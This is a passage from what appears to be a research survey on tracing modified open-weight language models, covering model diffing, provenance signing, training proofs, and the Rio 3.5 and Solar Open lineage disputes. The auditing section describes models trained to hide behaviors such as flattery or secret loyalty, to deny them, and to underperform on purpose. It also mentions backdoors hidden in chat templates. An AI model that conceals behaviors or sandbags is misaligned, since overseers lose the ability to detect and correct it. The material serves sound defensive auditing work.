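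Similar gradients don't prove that an example caused a behavior, so Reddy and colleagues also ran a retraining test. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against a set of unsafe answers and removed the top 20%. A standard attack succeeded 37% of the time against a Qwen model trained on the remaining data, compared with 47.7% against one trained on everything. Removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe from their content barely lowered the rate, to 47.3%. The gradient scores therefore picked up an effect on safety that the content judgments missed. The test provides little evidence about any one example, because it removed nearly 190,000 at once.

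The removed examples tended to include math solutions with error messages from failed code, and word problems that involve keeping track of numbers through a story. The researchers treat this only as a pattern worth investigating.

### Blind tests and simple alternatives

In most of these studies, the researchers had planted one change in the model, and they often knew what it was when they scored the results. Blind tests have been harder. In one that Kocher and colleagues describe, auditors were given five models and had to identify the two that deliberately underperformed on certain tests. They classified only one of the five correctly. In another, several teams tried to uncover the 52 hidden habits mentioned earlier, and some failed after tens of hours of work. Goel and colleagues point out that the rules didn't let the teams see the original model, so they couldn't have used model diffing.

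Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained each version not to admit to its behavior. An AI agent investigated each version and could guess the hidden behavior up to ten times. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied passages for the model under investigation to continue, and didn't need access to that model's weights.

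Tools that read the model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sometimes a tool produced the right evidence, but the agent failed to recognize it among the noise. These tools examined one model at a time, without comparing it to its parent, so the results don't directly test model diffing. But they suggest that a method's success can depend heavily on how the behavior was trained in, which an investigator usually won't know.

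Simple methods have also done about as well as more elaborate ones in direct comparisons. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that asking a language model to describe the differences between two models' answers worked about as well as a method based on learned features. In Bulut's experiments, a short script with fixed rules read the page of tokens nearly as accurately as the language model did. Bulut also ran both checkpoints on six example tasks and listed the tokens that had become more likely. With these lists, the same reader found 46 of the 47 backdoors, and 41 of the 48 in LoRA adapters, where reading the weights had revealed none.

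An investigator with both checkpoints should therefore probably compare their outputs first. This takes little effort, and she can follow up any unusual words with ordinary prompts. Weight-based methods are more useful when the model is dangerous or expensive to run, or when she finds nothing unusual in the outputs but still has reason to suspect the step.

### Several steps in one difference

Real chains often have gaps. Suppose an investigator has A and a model made from it in two steps, but nobody published the version in between. Subtracting A gives her

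ΔW = ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

ΔW, the sum of the two changes, would be the same if they had come in the opposite order, so no method that uses only ΔW can determine which came first. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW by direction and strength, and the resulting parts need not correspond to the two steps.

TRACE has a similar problem. If one party's fine-tune contributes 0.5 μ_C and the next party's contributes 0.5 μ_N, the total has an s_H of about 0.5. A single party who trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless data could produce the same score. Bao and colleagues say they haven't tested training in several stages. They did test a single stage with more varied data, drawing on many sources for 10,000 examples, up to 10% of which were harmful. The score still correlated strongly with the harmful share, at 0.979 and 0.992 on two models.

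Minder and colleagues tested differences that covered two steps, the broad chat training and a narrow fine-tune, by comparing narrowly trained chat models with the base models from before chat training. The agent identified the narrow training about as well as before. This is encouraging for cases where the narrow step caused the harm. But if a broad fine-tune had weakened the safeguards and someone had later trained the model on recipes, the agent would probably identify the recipe training instead.

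A merge raises the question of which parent to subtract. In the invented chain, subtracting A from D leaves both modifiers' changes at half strength. Subtracting B instead gives

D − B = ½(C − B)

This contains half of C's change minus half of B's, so a method could report the loss of something B had as something C added. Comparing B and C with A separately would be clearer. Even then, the investigator would have to build the merges with one update left out, because none of these studies tested a harm that needs two updates at once.

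### Quantized files and missing parents

If the investigator has only the 4-bit model E, subtracting A gives her the two modifiers' changes plus rounding error, which can be as large as a light fine-tune. The main directions of the modifiers' changes may still be detectable, because fine-tuning tends to be concentrated in a few directions while rounding error is spread across many. If the errors in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix behaved like independent random numbers, their strongest direction would have only about 1/32 of their total size. A change concentrated in one direction could then stand out even if it were much smaller than the total error, though real rounding errors aren't fully random. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which describes a way to screen image-model adapters for child sexual abuse material by their main direction of change, also predicts that this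 direction will survive a change of precision.

Comparing outputs or activations avoids the subtraction, but here too she should compare E with a copy of A quantized in the same way.

The wrong parent distorts a weight difference just as it distorts a behavioral comparison. If a model descends from one version of a base model and the investigator subtracts another, she gets

ΔW + (right parent − wrong parent)

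which also contains whatever the base model's developer changed between versions. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) shows how easily versions get mixed up. Among public adapters that seemed suitable for Llama 3.1, the study found one trained on Llama 3. Two of four adapters considered for version 0.3 of a Mistral model were made for earlier versions, and checking the size of their changes didn't reveal this. An adapter published as a separate file contains ΔW itself, so the wrong parent wouldn't spoil a reading of its weights. It would still spoil a comparison of outputs or activations.

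Sometimes the parent model isn't available. Zhong and Raghunathan applied Weight Watch directly to the weights of fine-tuned models, without subtracting the parent's weights. Detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. If an earlier ancestor is available, the investigator can usually do better by comparing the model with that ancestor, although the difference will then include every modification made since.

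## What repositories record about modifications, and what signed records and training proofs could add

An investigator wouldn't have to infer a model's ancestry if each modifier had recorded it. On Hugging Face, modifiers can record it in the model card, which is a free-text description of the model, or in a metadata field called base_model, where they can enter the parent model and the kind of change, such as a fine-tune or a quantization. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that this field is optional and that nobody verifies the entries.

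### What model pages contain

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30% of the more than 1.5 million models then on Hugging Face specified a parent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives a similar figure, 29.6% of about 1.92 million models. Neither count separates out models trained from scratch, which have no parent to enter, so neither gives the number of modifiers who left the field blank. Bin Adil and Aamir wrote in July 2026 that more than 60% of models document no parentage. They cite Horwitz and colleagues, but Horwitz and colleagues use that figure for models with no documentation at all.

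Estimates of how many models lack a card also differ. Horwitz and colleagues put the share at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that 33% of 1.86 million models had no card. The studies may have counted nearly empty cards differently, since Laufer and colleagues counted cards as short as 11 characters. In their data, almost every model with a recorded parent or child had a card, so the missing cards belong mostly to models with no recorded relatives. An investigator would need cards most for those models.

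Documentation also gets sparser along a chain. On average, a parent's card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Some recorded chains were nearly 40 generations deep, but even a five-step chain will be fully documented only about a third of the time if each modifier has an 80% chance of recording the parent.

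A recorded parent may also be too vague to use. Someone who has to subtract the parent from a model needs to know which version of Llama it was, for example, and not only that it belonged to the Llama family. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, asked experts to audit the evidence of parentage in 200 public records. The experts could identify one specific parent in 56 cases and a model family in 158. The audit was meant to check the study's labels, so these figures aren't an estimate for all of Hugging Face.

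Modifiers disclose their training data even less often. In the *Permissive-Washing* count, 7.1% of models listed a dataset in their metadata. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) found a figure of 39% among 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Popular models tend to have better documentation, but the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data has fallen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which examined the download history of 851,000 models, reports a drop from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

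The number of models is also growing quickly. Erfan and colleagues counted 2.94 million public models in 2026, and users had created about 1.15 million of them in 2025. Fixing the old pages by hand would be a huge job, although Hugging Face has asked volunteers to help fill in missing metadata.

### Records made at the time of a step

Software developers have similar problems with code that many people work on, and several of their tools also work for models. The simplest is a hash. Changing a single weight changes a file's hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same file by comparing hashes, which are a few dozen characters long.

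A digital signature links a file's hash to its publisher. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the publisher's software calculates the hash and signs it with a secret key. Managing secret keys is inconvenient, so Sigstore lets publishers use accounts they already have. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), the publisher logs in, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, applies this approach to all the files in a model's repository.

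Signing every file matters because attackers can hide backdoors outside the weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) cites backdoors in the chat template, a small file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects.

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for AI models and datasets. If a base model turns out to be faulty, its users can search these lists for everything built on it. But *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that such a list leaves out the process, such as who made a change and with what tools.

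A bill of materials compiled afterwards is also limited by the existing documentation. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to generate one for each of their 97,940 models, and the average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. The fields for training information and intended use were empty in every file, though this may be partly due to the tool.

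Signed build records document how something was built. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the SLSA framework, in which a record identifies who or what ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hash of every input. For a fine-tune, the inputs would include the parent model and the training data.

### What each party in the invented chain would sign

The signed records for the invented chain, from the base model A to the 4-bit copy E, could look like this:

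| Signer | Inputs, by hash | Procedure | Output, by hash | Can others repeat the step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of A | training data | training code and settings | A | hardly ever, because of the cost |
| First modifier | A, dataset | fine-tuning code, settings, random seed | B | only with the data, and perhaps not exactly |
| Second modifier | A, dataset | fine-tuning code, settings, random seed | C | only with the data, and perhaps not exactly |
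| Third modifier | B, C | linear merge, equal shares, software version | D | yes |
| Fourth modifier | D, calibration data | 4-bit method, software version and build settings | E | yes, if the record is complete |

An investigator with E would calculate its hash, find the record that lists it as an output, and read off the hash of D. Repeating this would take her back to A in a few minutes, without comparing any weights. She also couldn't confuse one version of a model with another, because each version has a different hash. If someone had kept copies of A, B and C, she could then build the merges that leave out one update.

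A missing record doesn't always make the chain impossible to trace. If C's maker signed nothing, D's record would still contain C's hash, and anyone who had downloaded C could check that their copy matched it. They would then know which file went into the merge, but not how C's maker produced it.

Even if everyone in the chain had signed an honest and complete record, D would still give harmful answers 40% of the time in the tests.

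Some false records would be easy to expose. If D's maker had recorded C but merged a different model, anyone could repeat the merge with C and get a different result. But B's maker could list a harmless dataset and train on something else. The signature would still be valid, because it shows only that the signer published this file and made this statement about it.

Hashes could also have helped with R1-1776, where Perplexity evaluated the 16-bit model but served an 8-bit copy that refused questions about Chinese politics. If the test report had included the hash of the tested file, an automatic check could have warned the company that it was deploying a different file.

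### Checking that a quantized copy is faithful

People who run models on their own computers usually download quantized copies, often made by somebody other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai point out that the developer's signature doesn't cover these copies. The person who quantized the model can sign the copy, but could also do so after tampering with the weights. To confirm that E is a faithful copy of D, another person has to quantize D and get exactly the same file. Debian, a version of Linux, can already rebuild more than 96% of its software packages into identical files.

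Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF model repositories in August 2026, two of which contained no GGUF model. For 148 of the other 198, the full-precision weights and any calibration data were publicly available. But none recorded the quantization software's full build environment (compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings), and only 19 gave the software's version.

These details can change the weights. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two possible scales for a group of weights are almost equally good, this rounding difference can decide which one the software chooses. The same version of the program produced different files on an Apple computer and a Linux computer for three of four quantization types. Turning off the combined operation made the files match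 for all four types and made no measurable difference to quality in the one model tested. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the program that most GGUF publishers use, still didn't turn it off by default.

The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that had published their inputs. Using only the information on the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files. After they added the arithmetic setting and the publisher's choice of precision for each matrix, seven of the eight files matched exactly. The eighth came from an older version of the software, and they never found the right settings for it.

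They also tried to reproduce one model's calibration statistics, which the quantizer uses to identify the most important weights. They used the same text as the publisher, but none of the 186 entries matched the publisher's exactly. Quantizing with the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 weight tables, so publishers need to share the original statistics as well as the text.

Liu and Tsai propose that quantizers sign a record of all these inputs. Independent volunteers would repeat the quantization and post the results in a public log, so ordinary users wouldn't have to. None of the signing standards they examined requires the calibration data, or enough detail about the build environment for someone else to recreate it.

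An exact match would clear E's maker of secretly altering the weights. It wouldn't show that E is safe, because someone could have prepared D so that quantizing it honestly makes it harmful, and repeating the quantization would reproduce the harmful file exactly. E's maker could also have chosen the calibration data maliciously. But if the calibration data is ordinary, a match gives the investigator good reason to look at an earlier step.

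### Proofs about training

A fine-tune is harder to check because repeating it takes more computing power and requires the data. One approach is proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The trainer saves regular checkpoints and logs the settings and the data used between checkpoints. A verifier then reruns training from some of the checkpoints and checks whether each rerun ends close to the next saved one. An exact match isn't required because different hardware can produce slightly different weights.

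Spot checks save work but can miss a small deception. If a log has N stretches, m of them are false and the verifier reruns k at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k stretches from N. Liu and Tsai use this formula for partial checks of quantized files. If five of 100 stretches are false, rerunning 20 at random gives about a 68% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 20%. A few dozen updates can remove a model's safety training, so a dishonest modifier might need only one false stretch.

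Proof of training data, which Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, is meant to confirm that the trainer used the listed data. It relies partly on the fact that models memorize recent training examples best. If a checkpoint isn't unusually good at predicting the data listed as used just before it was saved, the list is probably wrong. As with proof of learning, the verifier needs to see the data and the checkpoints, which many companies wouldn't allow.

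Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem by letting a trainer prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data that went into it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to LoRA. Because LoRA trains so few numbers, the proof takes roughly a tenth as much work as one for full fine-tuning. Proving each training step still takes about 17 seconds at rank 8 and 31 seconds at rank 16, so the proof for a 10,000-step fine-tune would take about 47 hours at rank 8 and 87 hours at rank 16. Checking the proof takes less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

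Casper and colleagues call it computationally prohibitive to prove the whole training of a model with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) agree, and in *zkLLMPoT* they prove something about the finished model instead. The trainer first commits to the weights by publishing a code that fixes them without revealing them, then proves what score the committed model gets on texts that an auditor cares about. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the parts of the calculation that Liang and colleagues measured took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify.

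Nobody needs such a proof for a model with public weights, because anyone can run the test. A proof could be useful if E were available only through a company's service. The company could prove E's score without releasing the model's weights, although the investigator would also need evidence that the service was running the committed model.

Another option is to use secure processors, which can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Erfan and colleagues mention several systems that use such statements to link a model to its training settings and dataset hashes. This takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone has to trust the hardware.

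All of these methods can show that a certain procedure ran on certain data, or that a model gets a certain score, but not that the step was harmless. Someone who fine-tunes a model on poisoned data can prove that she used exactly that data. Most research so far deals with simple properties, such as whether a particular dataset was included. Casper and colleagues note that many safety techniques are too hard to define precisely for this kind of proof, and they expect proofs of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications.

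A training proof could also rule out the undetectable backdoors that depend on secretly chosen random numbers, if it showed that the numbers came from a public source that the modifier didn't control.

### Adoption, and the burden on small contributors

Few developers seem to use these methods yet. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, but nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face. A proposed internet standard for recording a model's history, including the hashes of its source weights and quantized copies, was still an individual draft when Liu and Tsai reviewed it.

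Large developers' documentation leaves out most of this. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the documentation for ten model families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. These families came from the ten organizations with the most downloads among those that had released a foundation model in 2025. Six of the ten developers, however, described at least briefly how they had selected training data for safety. The documentation for six image and video models didn't mention provenance methods either. Developers may use methods they don't mention. The survey's provenance category covered watermarks, lineage tests and proofs of training, so the results reveal little about file signatures.

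Many contributors are individuals with no company behind them. In Longpre and colleagues' data, models made by unaffiliated users accounted for about 39% of downloads, counting only downloads within a year of a model's release. Signing a file takes almost no computing time, but these contributors have to learn how to do it. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a study of five signing systems that rely on existing accounts, concludes in its title that they move usability problems elsewhere rather than solve them. A proof that takes two days of computing is a much bigger burden for a hobbyist who fine-tuned a model over a weekend.

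A public log that links a model to an account could also expose a contributor who has good reasons to stay anonymous. Such contributors could sign with a key that isn't tied to their name. An investigator could then tell that the same person had published two models, but not who that person was.

Hugging Face's own records of who uploaded what may be enough for files that stay on the site. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) distinguishes cases where a repository's own controls are sufficient from cases where people need a signature they can check anywhere. Modified models often need such a signature because people copy them to other sites and convert them to other formats. Converting a file changes its hash, so whoever converts it would have to sign a new record.

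Automation could remove much of the work, since training software already writes many model cards and could add the parent's hash and the settings at the same time. Changes by a few publishers would also make a large difference. Of the 19 model cards in Liu and Tsai's sample that listed the quantization software's version, 18 came from two publishers that use standard templates. One account that republishes other people's models in convenient formats, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025.

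A malicious modifier could still leave out the record or sign a false one with a new account. As long as most honest contributors sign nothing either, a missing record is hardly evidence against anyone. Hugging Face could require uploaders to enter the parent model's hash, but some would enter the wrong one, by mistake or on purpose. The site could catch many wrong entries by comparing the uploaded model's weights with those of the stated parent, which is much easier than searching millions of models for an unknown parent.

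## Public disputes over where a model came from

The people who check a model's stated lineage are often developers whose own model was left out of it. They tend to publish their findings on GitHub or social media, and the accused company usually has to answer within days. Both sides have something to gain, so these disputes are a useful test of lineage evidence outside the laboratory.

### Rio 3.5: a merge with one parent missing

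IplanRio, the municipal IT company of Rio de Janeiro, published Rio-3.5-Open-397B in June 2026. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a blog post, uses Hugging Face's edit history to trace changes to the model card. In the original card, IplanRio said it had developed the model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. It credited the Qwen team but not Nex-AGI, a Chinese laboratory whose Nex-N2-Pro is also a fine-tune of that Qwen model.

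Nex-AGI filed a public complaint on GitHub on June 14. Nex-AGI's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) reports that Rio's weights are about 0.6 times Nex's plus 0.4 times Qwen's, and that the laboratory found no evidence of any training by IplanRio.

Part of the evidence came from the model's answers. Nex-AGI removed the system prompt that normally told the model "You are Rio" and asked it 120 questions about its identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers and Rio in none, and it recited Nex-AGI's description of itself word for word. This suggests that something from Nex reached Rio, but it doesn't show how. A model trained on text written by Nex-N2-Pro might learn the same name and description without receiving any of Nex-N2-Pro's weights.

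The weights gave stronger evidence. If Rio is a merge of Nex and Qwen, its difference from Qwen should be a fixed fraction of Nex's difference from Qwen:

Rio − Qwen ≈ α(Nex − Qwen)

AkitaOnRails lists the values of α that Nex-AGI found in different parts of the network, along with a cosine for how well each fits:

| Part of the network | Estimated share of Nex (α) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 0.571 | 0.993 |
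| Output matrix | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | 0.586 | 0.984 |

Everyone agreed that Rio descended from Qwen, so a strong resemblance to Nex was expected. The two should be compared with other fine-tunes that share a base. The changes made by such fine-tunes are usually close to perpendicular, and even the Bulgarian and Ukrainian fine-tunes for which the witness method of Li and colleagues gave the wrong answer had a cosine of only 0.58. The cosine of about 0.99 between Rio and Nex throughout the network is very hard to explain without shared weights.

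Nex-AGI describes the match as holding "to thousands of standard deviations". As with other lineage tests that have extremely small p-values, the remaining doubt is about the files and the reporting rather than chance.

The estimates are all slightly below 0.6, but that doesn't contradict the claim, because rounding can have this effect. Models usually store weights at 16 bits, and a light fine-tune may move many of them by only a few steps of the rounding grid. Suppose that Nex differs from Qwen by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps in five weights. An exact 0.6 merge should move them by 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 steps, which round to 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The best-fitting α is then

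(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×2 + 4×2 + 5×3) / (1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 5²) = 32/55 ≈ 0.58

and the cosine is 0.99. The five values are invented, and other values would give a somewhat different α, but a plain 0.6 merge could clearly produce figures like Nex-AGI's.

A small amount of extra training could also leave a small mismatch, so the figures don't prove that IplanRio did no extra training. Someone with copies of all three models could check by merging 0.6 of Nex with 0.4 of Qwen and comparing the result with Rio's published files. An exact match would be strong evidence that Rio was only a merge, but a mismatch would be weaker evidence of extra training, because different merging software or settings can also change the result.

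Showing which model descends from the other requires separate evidence. With Nex as the witness, Li and colleagues' witness method would wrongly identify Rio as Qwen's parent. Rio's change from Qwen is about 0.58 times as large as Nex's, so the method would give the right order only if the similarity between the two changes were below 0.29. The actual similarity is about 0.99. A fine-tune of Qwen that wasn't part of the merge would be a safer witness. In Li and colleagues' own tests, which merged two fine-tunes in equal parts or at 25% and 75%, the method placed at least 97.5% of the merges after the base model when it used every available witness.

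### What IplanRio admitted

According to AkitaOnRails, IplanRio corrected the card about an hour after the complaint. In the new card, Prefeitura do Rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, IplanRio names both parent models and apologizes. The card says the developers merged the two models and then trained the result to imitate a stronger model, but uploaded the merge instead of the final version. IplanRio also deleted many of the weight files.

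Gonçalves (2026), in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, reports that the company made a similar statement to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo. IplanRio confirmed the merge and said it had chosen merging partly because the method needs little computing power. It blamed the missing credit on human error. Both parent models' licenses allow modification, so the complaint was mainly about credit.

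The admission settles which models went into Rio, but not the exact proportions. Neither AkitaOnRails nor tarruda repeated Nex-AGI's calculation. In *Rio-3.5-Open-397B-GGUF*, the page for a quantized copy, tarruda cites the 0.6 and 0.4 figures but reports not having verified them.

Analyzing the file can't test IplanRio's separate claim that it was the wrong one, because the company agrees that the file contains only the merge. To test that claim, outsiders would need the final model or records of the training that produced it.

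Comparing the uploaded merge's performance with the scores on the original card could provide some evidence. *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, a re-upload that still carries that card, lists scores of 70.8 for Rio and 52.5 for Qwen on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1. If the uploaded merge scored about 70.8 under the same conditions, a further-trained model wouldn't be needed to explain the published results. If it scored much lower, IplanRio's account would become more plausible.

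On the AkitaOnRails blog's own programming test, Nex-N2-Pro scored 83 out of 100 and Qwen scored 42, so Rio's coding ability may well have come from Nex. But the blog didn't test Rio, and a merged model can do better or worse than either parent. To trace a harmful trait, an investigator would likewise have to test Qwen, Nex and Rio on the same prompts, which is possible here if someone kept the deleted files.

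The chain continued past Rio with tarruda's quantized copy, which stores each weight in about 2.5 bits on average, using calibration statistics from another user, bartowski. The copy's history therefore includes Alibaba's base model, a fine-tune, a merge and a quantization, much like the invented chain. tarruda credits both parent models and replaced Rio's chat template, which contained misleading information about the model's training. The re-upload with the original card still describes the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B", so someone who started from that page wouldn't learn about Nex.

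### Solar Open 100B: a high score that meant little

The South Korean company Upstage unveiled Solar Open 100B on December 30, 2025, as part of a government program to build independent Korean models. Five teams were competing, and the first evaluation, due in January, would eliminate one. On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, published an analysis suggesting that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

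His evidence was the cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm keeps the numbers inside a model within a manageable range, then multiplies each one by a learned weight. These weights normally start at 1 and usually stay positive, so their cosine similarity can be high even when the models are unrelated.

Take two lists of three weights, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). One rises where the other falls, yet their cosine similarity is

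(0.9×1.1 + 1.0×1.0 + 1.1×0.9) / (0.9² + 1.0² + 1.1²) = 2.98/3.02 ≈ 0.99

The score is high because every number is close to 1. Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before comparing the lists, which leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose correlation is −1.

The same thing happens with longer lists. Let c₁ and c₂ be each list's standard deviation divided by its average, and r the Pearson correlation. Then

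cosine = (1 + r c₁c₂) / √((1 + c₁²)(1 + c₂²))

If each list's standard deviation is a quarter of its average, two uncorrelated lists have a cosine similarity of 0.94, and perfect correlation raises it only to 1. A score that would be overwhelming evidence when comparing ordinary weight matrices, whose values are spread around zero, can therefore be uninformative when comparing LayerNorm weights.

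Sionic AI later withdrew the argument in a second analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. When the researchers used Pearson correlation, the similarity between Solar and GLM fell to about 0.01. They also compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, in case any copied layers had been moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for matching layers and 0.940 for mismatched ones, so the high score had little to do with which layers they compared.

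They added two comparisons that the original argument had needed:

| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM | disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar and Phi | developed independently | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | developed independently | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi, a Microsoft model, had a higher cosine similarity with both Solar and GLM than they had with each other, so by the original reasoning, Phi would have been a more likely source of Solar than Zhipu's GLM.

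The researchers also checked whether INTELLECT-3 matched GLM only because its developers had frozen the LayerNorm weights during fine-tuning. More than 90% of these weights in the first three layers had changed, though by small amounts, and the correlation was still about 1.

Sionic AI concedes that LayerNorm alone can't decide whether one model derives from another, and it labels Solar's relationship to GLM "Unclear" in its tables. That caution is reasonable because someone who copied a model and consistently reordered its 4,096 internal channels could also bring the Pearson correlation close to 0. Ruling this out would require checking the large weight matrices with one of the tests that allow for reordering.

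### Why the reported figures differ

Accounts of the original accusation give different similarity scores. KoreaTechDesk reported a cosine similarity of 96.8%, while Sionic AI's second analysis gives the original figure as 0.99. The main text of that analysis reports scores from 0.94 to 0.99 depending on the layer, with the highest at layer 27. The two figures may refer to different layers or to an average, but neither account explains the difference.

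The second analysis also contains an inconsistency. In an appendix, the matching layers average 0.9497 with a standard deviation of 0.0012. With 47 layers, a single layer at 0.99 would make the standard deviation at least 0.006, so these numbers can't all be right. The conclusion doesn't depend on which is wrong, because the independent Phi pairs also score about 0.99.

Another figure changed meaning as it spread. Digital Today reported that LayerNorm makes up about 0.0004% of Solar's weights. This fits the architecture, since 48 layers, each with two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm weights, contain about 393,000 of the model's 100 billion weights. KoreaTechDesk instead reported that 0.0004% of the parameters matched GLM's and that the rest were unique, which examining the LayerNorm weights alone could not show.

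The test can be useful even though it examines only a tiny part of the model. The same part was enough to recognize INTELLECT-3 as a descendant of GLM. Ko's mistake was to use a score without comparing it with scores for unrelated models.

### Upstage opens its training records

Upstage responded on January 2 with a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, also streamed online. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints. According to KoreaTechDesk, the records showed a model that began with random weights and large prediction errors, which gradually shrank over about three months of training.

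These records are more direct evidence of the model's origin than the LayerNorm scores. The ministry running the program said a model built from scratch must start from random weights and have a complete, traceable training history. A descendant of GLM would normally start with much lower errors because its weights would already be trained.

However, the records came from the accused company, and a graph of falling errors would be easy to fake. A set of checkpoints is harder to fake because a verifier can rerun parts of the training and compare the earliest checkpoints with GLM. The ministry said it would do more checks before the evaluation.

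Upstage also compared the tokenizers. Solar's vocabulary had 196,000 entries and GLM's about 150,000, with about 80,000 in common. Kim called this a 41% overlap, below the 70% or more that he said is typical of tokenizers from one family. As a share of GLM's smaller vocabulary, the overlap is 53%, still below 70%. But a different tokenizer doesn't prove that the weights have a different origin, since developers can replace a model's tokenizer and train the model to use the new one.

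The accusation changed during the dispute. The Asia Business Daily reports that Ko later found similar distributions in another set of weights, the token embeddings, but attributed them to nearly identical architectures and training code. He then claimed that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without saying so. Kim replied that major developers don't publish their training code, so Upstage couldn't have copied it. He acknowledged using parts of an open-source codebase to help others run the model, and said Upstage had corrected the license notice.

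Reusing GLM's code might matter for credit or for the rules of a government program, but it wouldn't make Solar a descendant of GLM. A harmful behavior in GLM's weights couldn't pass to Solar through reused code.

### Pangu Pro MoE and the shape of a curve

In an earlier dispute, in July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI also cited a correlation as evidence that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer of both models, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the models in how this spread changed from layer to layer. Huawei denied basing Pangu on another company's model.

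Critics objected that the statistic could also be high for unrelated models. It subtracts the average, which avoids the problem with Ko's original score, but it can still pick up trends that many models share. For example, if some property increases with depth as 1, 2, 3, 4 in one model and 2, 3, 5, 5 in another, the correlation is 0.95, even though the individual weights could be completely different.

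Sionic AI found that the overall size of the LayerNorm weights tends to grow with depth in both Solar and GLM, although the correlation between the weights within matching layers is about 0. Someone who compared only the sizes could therefore find a strong similarity that doesn't appear in the individual weights.

Later research on fingerprints supports the caution. The method of Chen, Shang and Liu, which also compares one number per layer, gave two models from different companies a score of 0.62. Unrelated models therefore shouldn't be expected to score zero, and a high score needs support from tests that compare the weights more directly. The result doesn't show that a score of 0.927 is ordinary for unrelated models.

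### Rakuten AI 3.0 and known relatives

A model's configuration file, a text file that tells software how to load the model, is sometimes enough to show where the model came from. The file for Rakuten AI 3.0, from the Japanese company Rakuten, pointed to DeepSeek-V3, which settled the question of its origin. Anyone can read such a file without downloading the weights, so it makes sense to check it first.

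If a publisher disputes where its model came from, a configuration file is weaker evidence than a weight comparison. The file may name only the architecture, which independently trained models can share. A publisher who wants to hide a model's origin can also edit the file, so the absence of another company's name proves very little.

Investigators can also test their methods on models whose ancestry nobody disputes. Chang and colleagues tested two methods on NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron model, which has a documented descent from Qwen. INTELLECT-3 served the same purpose in the Solar dispute. A successful test shows that a method can detect a real descendant, but not how often it wrongly flags an unrelated model as one.

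### What separated the strong claims from the weak ones

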